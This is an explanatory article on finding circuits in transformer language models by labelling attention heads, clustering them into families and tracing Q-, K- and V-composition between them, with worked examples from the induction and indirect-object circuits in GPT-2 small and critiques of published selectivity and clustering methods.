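# Finding circuits in transformers by grouping attention heads and tracing the connections between them

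## Attention heads, families of heads and circuits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it makes these predictions. Researchers in this field often look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components that together produce one behaviour, such as repeating a name that occurred earlier in the text.

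One way to find a circuit is to start from attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The researcher labels heads by what they do, groups similar heads into families, measures which heads read what other heads wrote, and joins the linked heads into a candidate circuit. The researcher then tests whether the candidate matters by experimenting on the running model. Carrying out these steps, or judging someone else's result, requires a fairly exact understanding of what a head is and how two heads can be linked.

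### The residual stream and the attention head

Every token position in a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token, plus in many models an embedding of its position. Each component adds its output to this vector, and each later component takes its input from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector at position $i$, on entry to a given layer, as an exact sum:

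$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at that position. Because the sum is exact, a researcher can split any head's input into the contributions of earlier components.

Most of the examples below come from GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

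A head has four weight matrices. Three of them ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) project the residual stream from 768 dimensions down to 64, giving a query, a key and a value at each position. The fourth ($W_O$) projects back up to 768. $W_Q$ acts together with $W_K$, and $W_V$ with $W_O$, so it is easier to work with the product of each pair.

The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, decides where the head attends. The score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ (or to $i$ itself) is

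$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

and a softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, decides what the head writes from the positions it attends to:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Both products are 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, because the matrices being multiplied share an inner dimension of 64. The formulas leave out a scaling constant and the normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the stream before each layer. In "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word "circuit" means a product of weights inside one head, whereas the circuits that this method is meant to find span several heads.

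### How one head connects to another

In an attention head, tokens attend to tokens. The attention pattern has one row and one column per token position and none for other heads, so the phrase "heads that attend to one another", which people sometimes use, is wrong if taken literally. A head in layer 5 depends on a head in layer 2 only if the layer-2 head added something to the residual stream at some position and the layer-5 head's matrices read it from there.

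Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so they cannot read each other's output. Heads in different layers can be linked, but not necessarily. As Elhage and colleagues point out, each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

Where a later head does read an earlier one, there are three ways for it to happen:

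- In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries. It changes which positions the later head attends to from the place where the earlier head wrote.
- In K-composition the output enters the keys. It changes which queries will match the position where the earlier head wrote.
- In V-composition the output enters the values. The attention pattern stays as it was, but the later head now moves something that the earlier head put there.

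Q- and K-composition both act on the attention pattern, so they allow patterns that neither head could produce alone. In the simpler case of V-composition, the two heads behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. For example, two previous-token heads in a row move information two positions forward. For all three types of composition, the size of the relevant product of weights gives a first estimate of a link's strength, but confirming that the model uses the link requires running it.

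### The two-head induction circuit

The standard example is a text of the form "A B … A", where A and B are any two tokens, and two attention heads are enough to predict that B comes next.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back, to A, and writes a trace of A into the stream. The stream at B now holds two things, the token B itself and a record that the token before it was A.
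2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, A. The key at B contains the trace that the previous-token head left there, and this matches the query. The later head therefore attends to B.
3. The OV circuit of the later head copies B to the current position and raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The later head is an induction head, and the link between the two is K-composition. It is easy to see in the formula for the score. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, and the previous-token head puts all its attention on A, the later head's score from the second A to B is roughly

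$$e_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \left( e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A \right)$$

The first term compares A with B, and we have no reason to expect it to be large. The second compares A with the trace of A, and it is large whenever the combined matrix $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ matches a token with itself. None of this depends on which tokens A and B are, so the mechanism works even on random sequences. The mechanism needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models.

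An induction circuit needs at least two heads but can include more. After fixing a bug in their code, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. A different circuit can also produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes one that uses Q-composition. A duplicate-token head finds the earlier A and writes its position into the stream at the second A, and the induction head uses that position in its query to find the token that came next. This only works in models that put position embeddings into the stream.

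The definition of an induction head therefore matters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it purely by behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. This definition doesn't specify which earlier head the induction head reads from, or by which of the two routes.

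### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit of attention heads is much larger. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct answer, the indirect object "Mary". They found 26 heads that carry out something close to a simple procedure: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They sorted these heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the positions refer to the example sentence.

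| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Writes | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | a trace of "John" at "went" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | where the name stood before | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | the same information, by another route | S-inhibition heads |
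| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | which name to avoid | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | "Mary" | the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" | the output |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | "Mary", mostly once the name movers are gone | the output |

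The main path through the circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads write their output at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read it through their values and move it to the end of the sentence. There it enters the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" rather than the first "John" and copy the name they attend to. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) later used one connection of each kind from this set as test cases for how heads communicate in *Talking Heads*.

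This line mostly carries the position where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences, some with other names and some with the order of the names reversed. They measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". The results fit $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference, so the position of the name counts for more than twice as much as its identity. $S_{pos}$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{tok}$ is 1 if the identity information is intact, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is unrelated.

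A functional label describes what a head does on the inputs chosen to measure it, and the head's role in a particular circuit may be different. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are correctly labelled induction heads, since they are among the five heads in the model with the highest induction scores on random repeated text. But copying the next token would not help in this sentence, because "went" is not the answer. The circuit instead uses their output as a position signal.

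The 26 heads also don't perform the task on their own. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit describes how information moves between positions in a model whose other parts keep working.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) calls this decomposition the canonical reference for circuits of its kind, and later researchers have re-examined individual heads in it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits the weights of heads into smaller components, confirms that head 3.0 mainly writes a duplicate-token signal. In 4.11, the previous-token head, some of the components behind its attention from "went" to "John" respond to names and to tokens that follow names. This suggests that the head is somewhat more sensitive to content than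 its label implies.

### Similar heads and linked heads

The rows of the table are families, and the circuit runs across the rows. Most of the method's difficulties come from confusing the two.

Heads in one family do similar things, so they can often stand in for one another. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit joins heads that do different things, with later heads depending on the output of earlier ones. For example, head 4.11 attends to the previous token, and head 5.5 attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Any reasonable measure of similarity between attention patterns will correctly put these heads in different clusters, but induction depends on the link between them. Clustering by similarity therefore cannot yield a circuit by itself, because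 even a perfect clustering of all 144 heads would not show how the clusters connect or which ones are involved in the Mary and John task.

Even the claim about substitution has limits. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports two kinds of induction head, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole words or phrases. When the token-level heads were ablated, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Grouping both kinds into a single "induction" family would hide this difference.

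Heads can also be clustered by co-activation, the tendency to be active on the same inputs, rather than by similar function. This looks more promising for finding circuits, because a head and the head that reads its output may be active together. But Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gives three possible explanations for such a cluster. The heads may jointly carry out a function. They may only respond to the same upstream cause and add little to the output. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels, in which case removing them might help. Xu uses ablation to distinguish these cases, since they can all produce the same cluster.

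Xu also uses the word "circuit" more loosely than the indirect-object work does, for any group of heads whose removal damages the relevant behaviour. His clearest example is a group of five heads in OLMo 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Removing them did more damage on average than removing random sets of five from the same layer, which shows that this family of heads matters. But the heads don't form a linked circuit, because all five are in layer 0 and none can use another's output as input.

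Grouping heads by their connections can put heads that behave differently in the same group. Wang scored the links between heads from the weights and found a community in GPT-2 small that contains five induction heads and two of the three name movers. Such a group is still an unordered set, so someone has to work out which heads read from which others, and for what purpose.

### The procedure in five steps

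Wang and colleagues worked backwards by hand. They first asked which heads act directly on the output, then which heads act on those, and so on. At each stage they used path patching, which changes one head's output only along chosen routes, and they named the heads after finding them. This needs a known behaviour to start from and a good deal of judgement about which route to follow next. The method described here takes the indirect-object circuit as its model of a finished result, but reaches for it in a different order:

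1. Label: measure what each head does on chosen inputs, and give it a functional label where the measurement supports one.
2. Cluster: group the heads into families, by label or by some other measure of similarity, so that a few dozen groups replace hundreds of heads.
3. Connect: measure which later heads read which earlier heads, and whether through queries, keys or values, from the weights or by running the model.
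4. Assemble: choose the families and connections that could together produce the behaviour, and write them down as a candidate circuit with a stated role for each part.
5. Test: ablate the candidate's heads and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size, preferably in the same layers. Then disable the rest of the model and see whether the candidate still produces the behaviour.

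## Giving each head a functional label

Some researchers label a head by the positions it attends to. Others work out what it writes from its OV circuit, or test whether its output contains information about a task. The label "induction head" may therefore be based on different evidence in different papers, and anyone who reuses a label needs to know what evidence it was based on.

### Attention to a target position

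The most direct method is to give the model text in which a head with a certain function should attend to a known position, then measure the head's attention to that position. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each made of random filler with a pair A B somewhere inside and a second A at the end. For every head, Xu measures the attention from the last A to six targets.

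| Label | Target, seen from the last token |
|---|---|
| Induction | the B that followed the earlier A |
| Duplicate-token | the earlier A |
| Previous-token | the token just before |
| First-token | the first token of the sequence |
| Self | the last token itself |
| Local | the tokens two to five places back, averaged |

Xu divides a head's attention to the target by a baseline and calls the ratio selectivity. Each head gets the label with the highest selectivity, provided it is at least 30. The threshold for including a head in a circuit is higher, at 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads, which tend to have much higher ratios.

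The threshold of 50 comes from one model, Pythia 410M, where removing every head that scored above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. Xu applied it to three larger models and checked it afterwards. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads, but in Pythia 1B, 30 selects six heads and 50 selects only three. The three excluded heads do contribute to induction. For a first pass that should miss nothing, Xu suggests a threshold of 2, just above what heads score on randomly chosen targets.

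The labels also depend somewhat on where in the text the measurement starts. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu repeated the labelling from five starting positions. Eleven of the 14 self heads and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept the same label at all five. Roughly a fifth of the labels taken from a single position are therefore unreliable, but a researcher can fix this with little extra computation by measuring from several positions.

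More basically, Xu's screen only measures attention. It doesn't check whether a head raises the score of the token it attends to, which Olsson and colleagues also require of an induction head. The screen also only detects literal repetition. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool from Anthropic for inspecting heads and use it to show an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream", and its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Random tokens don't rhyme, so a test on random sequences can't detect this behavior.

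### What the selectivity ratio is divided by

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints the following formula for selectivity, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions:

$$\text{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004. A ratio of 30 means the head puts about 0.12 of its attention on the target, and ratios of 50 and 100 mean about 0.20 and 0.39. The ratio reaches its maximum of 255 when the head puts all of its attention on the target.

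But the same paper reports a previous-token head in the 124-million-parameter model with a selectivity of 27,776, and two in Pythia 1B with selectivities of 1.1 million and 98 million. A head in Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124. Under the printed formula, these two numbers would add up to 1.6 times the head's total attention.

Xu almost certainly measured the baseline separately for each head, as the head's average attention to positions other than the target. The impossible ratios point to this, and so does an experiment on a smaller model with 51 million parameters, where the paper lists each head's measured attention to other positions, labels that column "baseline", and divides by it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) also reports that for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B the baseline values were too small for 16-bit numbers,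 which made the ratios undefined. A fixed baseline of 1/255 is easily large enough for 16 bits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) describes the screen as attention to the target relative to a "uniform-other baseline", which could mean a fixed or a measured baseline but sounds more like a measured one.

If all 255 other positions count towards the average, a head that puts a share $a$ of its attention on the target has the ratio

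$$\text{sel} = \frac{255\,a}{1-a}$$

The thresholds of 30, 50 and 100 correspond to attention shares of about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.28. At the lowest threshold, the ratio is close to the printed formula, so the choice between them makes little difference to which heads get a label. The choice matters a lot at high values, because the ratio grows without limit as $a$ approaches one. A selectivity of 27,776 means that 99.1% of the attention is on the target, and 98 million means 99.9997%. The second head's selectivity is thousands of times higher, but it attends to the previous token only slightly more. Attention shares are easier to compare, and a researcher who reports selectivity should give them too.

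Anyone repeating the screen also has to decide whether to count the first token among the "other" positions. Suppose a head puts 97% of its attention on the first token, 2% on the induction target and the remaining 1% evenly on everything else. Its induction selectivity is about 5 if the baseline includes the first token, which fails every threshold, and about 500 if it doesn't, which passes easily. Many heads in larger models attend mostly to the first token, so this choice could change the list of selected heads considerably.

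### Why first-token heads crowd out other labels

Trained language models put a lot of attention on the first token whatever the text is about, a pattern called the attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its attention somewhere. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* finds that between 54% and 78% of all heads get the first-token label in three models of the one-billion-parameter class. Xu's two companion papers give slightly different ranges for the same models, 52–81% and 43–78%. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers at any of the training checkpoints examined.

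In such a model, the best label for most heads is "first-token", even for heads that do something else on certain text. For example, the head in Pythia 410M with the ratios 287 and 124 (head 14 of layer 11) has first-token as its best label, but removing it alone cuts the model's induction accuracy by half.

Xu instead screens heads for one job at a time. For induction, this means taking every head whose induction selectivity is above the threshold, whatever its other scores. In Pythia 410M this finds 11 induction heads among 384, whereas ranking heads by general specialisation and then taking each one's best label found only one among the top 80. The drawback of dropping the best label is that one head can appear in several lists, but that seems right for a head that does several things.

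### Ranking heads by participation ratio

That ranking of heads by general specialisation uses a number which Xu calls the participation ratio. It needs no labels and no target positions. The researcher takes one head's output at the last token of each of the $N$ test sequences and stacks these vectors into a matrix with $N$ rows. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix measure how much the output varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From them Xu computes

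$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If a head writes the same vector for every text, only one $p_i$ is above zero and the participation ratio is 1. If its output spreads evenly over 20 directions, the ratio is 20. In other fields, "participation ratio" usually means $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives the same values in these two cases but a lower one when the output is spread unevenly. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, Xu's version gives 1.38 and the usual one gives 1.22, so published numbers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

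In the 51-million-parameter model, the participation ratio reflected how much a head's output varied between texts. Xu trained the model on children's stories mixed with a task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. At training step 400, four heads in the first layer had ratios of about 2 because they wrote nearly the same thing for every text. By step 800, the ratios were above 20. The heads had begun to attend to the code word's position, and their output now varied a great deal because there were 512 possible code words.

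To rank heads, Xu adds up the participation ratio over the whole of training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(PR_t - 1,\, 0)\; \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

Here $t$ runs over saved checkpoints. The sum favours heads whose output depends on content for a long stretch of training. A simpler ranking, by the difference between a head's highest and lowest ratio, works poorly on the Pythia models because their first-layer heads start at a ratio of about 60, when their weights are still random, and then fall. For the 124-million-parameter model, the advantage of the sum is smaller than the reported figures suggest. Of the sum's top 30 heads, 97% have a recognisable label, compared with 93% for the simpler ranking, a difference of one head. Xu also points out that the sum's top five heads have an average selectivity of 5,791, compared with 155 for the simpler ranking, but a single head with a selectivity of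 27,776 accounts for almost all of that difference.

The ranking doesn't identify what a head does, and in larger models it isn't very good at finding task-specific heads. Generic heads from the first two layers fill the top places in the one-billion-parameter models, and only 3 of the 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M rank in the top 30. Computing the ranking also requires checkpoints from throughout training, which most developers don't publish, although Xu suggests using several samples of text at the final checkpoint instead. Someone who knows which function they are looking for can skip the ranking and screen all the heads for it directly.

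*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also uses the ranking to argue that a constant 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models from 124 to 410 million parameters. Xu labels 28 of 144 heads in one model, 27 of 144 in the second and 65 of 384 in the third. But Xu only looked for labels among the top 30 heads of the smaller models and the top 80 of the larger one, which is 20.8% of the heads in each case. The labelled fraction therefore couldn't exceed 20.8%, and it mainly reflects that most top-ranked heads get a label. A separate count, of heads that score higher on the induction target than on nearly all random targets, gives about 18% for the two Pythia models in this size range. For the one-billion-parameter models it gives 26%, 5% and 27%, and Xu accepts that the constancy isn't universal.

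### Labels from what a head writes

A head's OV circuit can be read off the weights without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this into a general labelling method called MAPS. For a token $s$ that the head attends to and a token $t$ that the model might predict, they compute

$$M_{st} = u_t^\top\, W_{OV}\, e_s$$

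where $e_s$ is the embedding of $s$, and $u_t$ is the vector by which the model scores $t$ at the output. A large value means that the head raises the score of $t$ when it attends to $s$. If a head maps countries to capitals, the entry for "France" and "Paris" should be among the highest in the row for "France".

To test for a known relation, MAPS takes a list of token pairs and counts how often the second token is among the top $k$ in the row of the first. For most models and relations, $k$ is 10. A head gets the relation's label if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold that Elhelo and Geva chose by comparison with heads that had random weights. Because the threshold is quite low, a head with the "country to capital" label may fail to promote the right capital for most countries.

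They tried 20 relations on six models and checked the scores against what the heads write when the models run. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was weaker for some, such as mapping a product to its company (0.46) or a word to its last letter (0.67, or 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the text).

Removing the labelled heads also had the expected effect. Pythia 12B normally names a country's capital correctly in 97% of cases. Removing the heads that MAPS ranked highest for this relation reduced this to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 95%. This is strong evidence that the labels identify heads that matter, but not that the circuit is small, because the test allowed up to 150 heads to be removed. The random heads also came from anywhere in the model rather than from the same layers as the labelled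 ones.

MAPS can also describe a head without a list of relations. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit amplifies most, lists the five tokens that each one promotes, and asks GPT-4o (then a leading OpenAI model) whether the list shows a pattern. Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last ones. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. These figures are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, since all three models are old. A better model might well find more patterns, but it would still be limited to what the OV matrix contains.

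The matrix only contains relations between pairs of tokens. A previous-token head is defined by where it attends, which MAPS ignores, and the function of a head that writes a position doesn't appear as token pairs. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of a name, so a list of the tokens they promote would miss most of what they do.

MAPS classified the circuit's name movers and negative name movers as heads that copy or suppress names. It also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small that do similar things and had not appeared in earlier work. These heads may take part in other tasks, or in none that anyone has studied. The label "copies names" therefore fits far more heads than this circuit uses, and a head's weights alone don't show when the model uses it.

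### Labels from task data

A third approach starts from a task and labels heads by their behaviour on it. The simplest version adapts the attention screen. For the Mary and John sentences, Xu calls a head a name mover if, at the end of the sentence, it attends more to the indirect object than to either mention of the other name. The score is a ratio:

$$\text{name-mover score} = \frac{\text{attention to "Mary"}}{\text{the larger of the attentions to the two mentions of "John"}}$$

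A head is a candidate S-inhibition head if it puts at least 0.1 of its attention on "John", and at least twice as much as on "Mary". These labels take their names from the indirect-object circuit but are based on much less evidence. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, whereas a head passes Xu's screen just by attending to the right word. The difference is visible in Pythia 1B, where removing the five best-scoring name movers slightly improved the model's accuracy.

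Reasoning usually has no single position that a head should attend to, so *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. It splits complex questions into simpler sub-questions, tags each with the function it needs, such as retrieving a fact or drawing a logical inference, and looks for the heads whose output best predicts that function. Masking these heads made the models worse at reasoning tasks. A similar study of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, reports the same result for questions about pictures.

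These labels are much broader than "previous-token", and it is harder to say exactly what they imply about a head. A probe can succeed because the head performs the function, because an earlier component performed it and the head passes on a trace of the result, or because questions of one type tend to use certain words. A drop in accuracy when a head is masked helps to rule out that the head is irrelevant, but the head could be doing something basic that all the tasks need. To label a head "logical inference", one would want to see that masking it harms inference clearly more than retrieval, and harms inference more than masking other heads from the same layers does.

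### Heads with several jobs

All of these methods produce misleading labels if a head does several unrelated things and the researcher only tests for one. Luger and colleagues looked for such cases by examining heads on a broad range of text. One was an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as a line-width head. At a line break it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model to work out how long the line is. On ordinary text it turned out to do two more things:

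- In years, it attends from the last three digits to the first. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head connects them.
- In long words that the model splits up, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

These three behaviours could have been a single one. To check, Luger and colleagues took the head's queries, keys and outputs on the token pairs where it had the largest effect, and projected them onto the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. This makes it fairly likely that the head treats them differently, but doesn't prove it, because directions with a lot of variation need not be the ones that affect attention.

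Even the description "connects the parts of a year" was too broad. In a test that changed the year but kept the rest of the sentence the same, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cut-off wasn't apparent from the individual examples.

A second head had a label that was too narrow. Earlier work had called it an answer selection head, because in multiple-choice questions it attends to the correct answer and copies its letter. But none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it did something similar when the model classified the sentiment of a text or worked out who speaks next in a dialogue. In each case, when the model was about to produce some content, the head attended to matching content that the model had marked as relevant. This time the projections showed one continuous cloud.

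Evidence from the weights suggests the same thing. Researchers can break a model's activity into features, which are directions that each represent something fairly specific, such as "correct answer". Several features that mean roughly "this is the relevant content" are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, general job, though they say they aren't fully convinced. They don't have a description precise enough to test against new examples, which is a fair standard for any label.

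The tokens that a third head attended to were a misleading guide to its function. This head attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong there. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, one of them wrongly, it attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was hard to see on real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head read it through its keys. This is K-composition, and a label based on which words the head attends to could not have captured it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

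It is not well known how common such heads are. The best-known estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activity down into features, to the attention layers of GPT-2 small. They estimated that over 90% of the model's heads do several jobs. MAPS gives much lower figures. Of the heads it could label, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one of its four categories. These estimates don't really conflict, because MAPS tested only 20 relations and its figures don't count a head with two jobs in the same category. But neither gives a reliable number for current models.

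A head with several jobs can still play a clear role in a circuit. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and a later head can read just one of them. But giving each head exactly one label fails, so it is safer to keep all of a head's scores, along with the kind of text each was measured on, and to use the label with the highest score as a convenient name.

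## Grouping heads into families by clustering

Once the heads have labels, the next step is to cluster them into families, which can also group heads that no existing label fits. Clustering requires choosing which numbers describe a head, how to measure the distance between two heads, which algorithm forms the groups, how many groups to form, and what chance result to compare the groups with. The first choice probably matters most, because no algorithm can separate two heads with identical descriptions.

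| Description of a head | Two heads count as similar if | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of its attention patterns | their patterns look alike across many texts | what the heads write |
| Attention profile on one task | they attend to the same parts of the task's input | what the heads write, and all other tasks |
| Spectrum of its QK weights | their QK matrices have similar singular values | which directions the heads read, and the whole OV circuit |
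| Change over training | a measure of the head follows a similar curve | what the heads compute |
| Co-activation | their attention is concentrated on the same inputs | where the heads attend and what they write |

### The shape of attention patterns

An attention pattern is a square grid of numbers, and people recognise many heads by the shapes in it. A previous-token head produces a line just below the diagonal, and a first-token head produces a stripe down the left edge. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a project with interactive tools, computes handcrafted features for each pattern and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the patterns vary most. It represents each head as a cloud of points, one per pattern, and measures the distance between two heads as the distance between their clouds. A cloud preserves more information than an average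 of the head's patterns. If a head does two different things, its points can form two separate groups, and their average may resemble neither.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, learn the features instead. They treat each pattern as a 256 × 256 image, hide half of it, and train a vision model to fill in the rest. The model's internal summary of the image, a list of 512 numbers, serves as its features. They apply this method to StarCoder2, a family of code models, on Java completion tasks. For each head, they compress the summaries to eight numbers each and cluster them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

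This groups the patterns within each head, rather than grouping heads into families. Katzy and colleagues ran up to 1,920 clusterings per model, one for each head, because clustering all the patterns together would have taken too much computation. The results suggest how varied a head's behaviour is, but the third cluster of one head has no relation to the third cluster of another. To find families, a researcher would still have to compare the heads, perhaps by measuring the distance between their clouds of patterns.

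The learned features also separate some patterns that a person would group. Square blocks along the diagonal appeared in many heads, but blocks of different sizes ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the vision model treating each pattern as one complete image. As a control, they gave the models random tokens. Few recognisable structures remained, and the square blocks disappeared, so the blocks probably depend on structure in the code. Anyone who clusters patterns can repeat this check with little effort.

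The shape of a head's attention pattern doesn't show what the head matches on. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers may match words with their translations or with related words, such as "aunt" with "uncle". Both kinds attend back to the token after a match, so their patterns can look alike.

### Attention profiles on one task

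A narrower description records where a head attends in a fixed task. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which people or models see seven symbols, such as AAABAAA, and supply the eighth, here B. They wanted to know whether heads whose outputs resemble human brain recordings matter for solving the puzzle, so they clustered only the 20 most brain-like heads in each of 17 models.

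There are eight patterns of symbols. Let $a_{pq}$ be a head's average attention from the end of the prompt to symbol $q$ in pattern $p$. The profile consists of the 56 numbers

$$f_{pq} = \frac{a_{pq}}{\sum_{q'} a_{pq'}} - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{p'} \frac{a_{p'q}}{\sum_{q'} a_{p'q'}}$$

The second term removes any general preference for a position, such as always attending to the last symbol. The distance between two heads is $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their profiles.

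Pinier and colleagues used average linkage, which starts with each head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest mean distance between them. They cut the resulting tree at a distance of 0.50, but two heads in the same cluster can still correlate below 0.50. Suppose A and B are at distance 0.1, A and C at 0.3, and B and C at 0.6. A and B merge first, and C then joins them at a mean distance of 0.45, although B and C correlate at only 0.4.

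The cut produced between 3 and 13 clusters per model, with three in Llama-3.1 70B. One of those three contained nine heads that attended mostly to the symbol that occurs only once, which Pinier and colleagues called novelty heads. Another contained seven repetition heads, which attended mostly to repeated symbols. All 17 models had a cluster with a novelty-like profile among their three largest, and 13 had one with a repetition-like profile.

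The profiles recur across models, which is good evidence that they aren't an accident of one. However, when Pinier and colleagues compared every head with the two average profiles, a head's similarity to one was negatively correlated with its similarity to the other (−0.83). The two names therefore mostly describe opposite ends of one scale rather than two separate families. Across the models, 47% of all heads matched the novelty profile at a correlation of at least 0.50, which is too many for a family meant to narrow down a search.

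These groups are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the profiles are divided by the total attention to the seven symbols, so a head that puts 1% of its attention there can have the same profile as one that puts 90% there. Second, in five of the eight patterns, the only symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, so the profile can't be used to distinguish attention to something unusual from attention to the answer. Pinier and colleagues warn that heads with similar profiles don't necessarily perform the same computation.

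### Weights and training history

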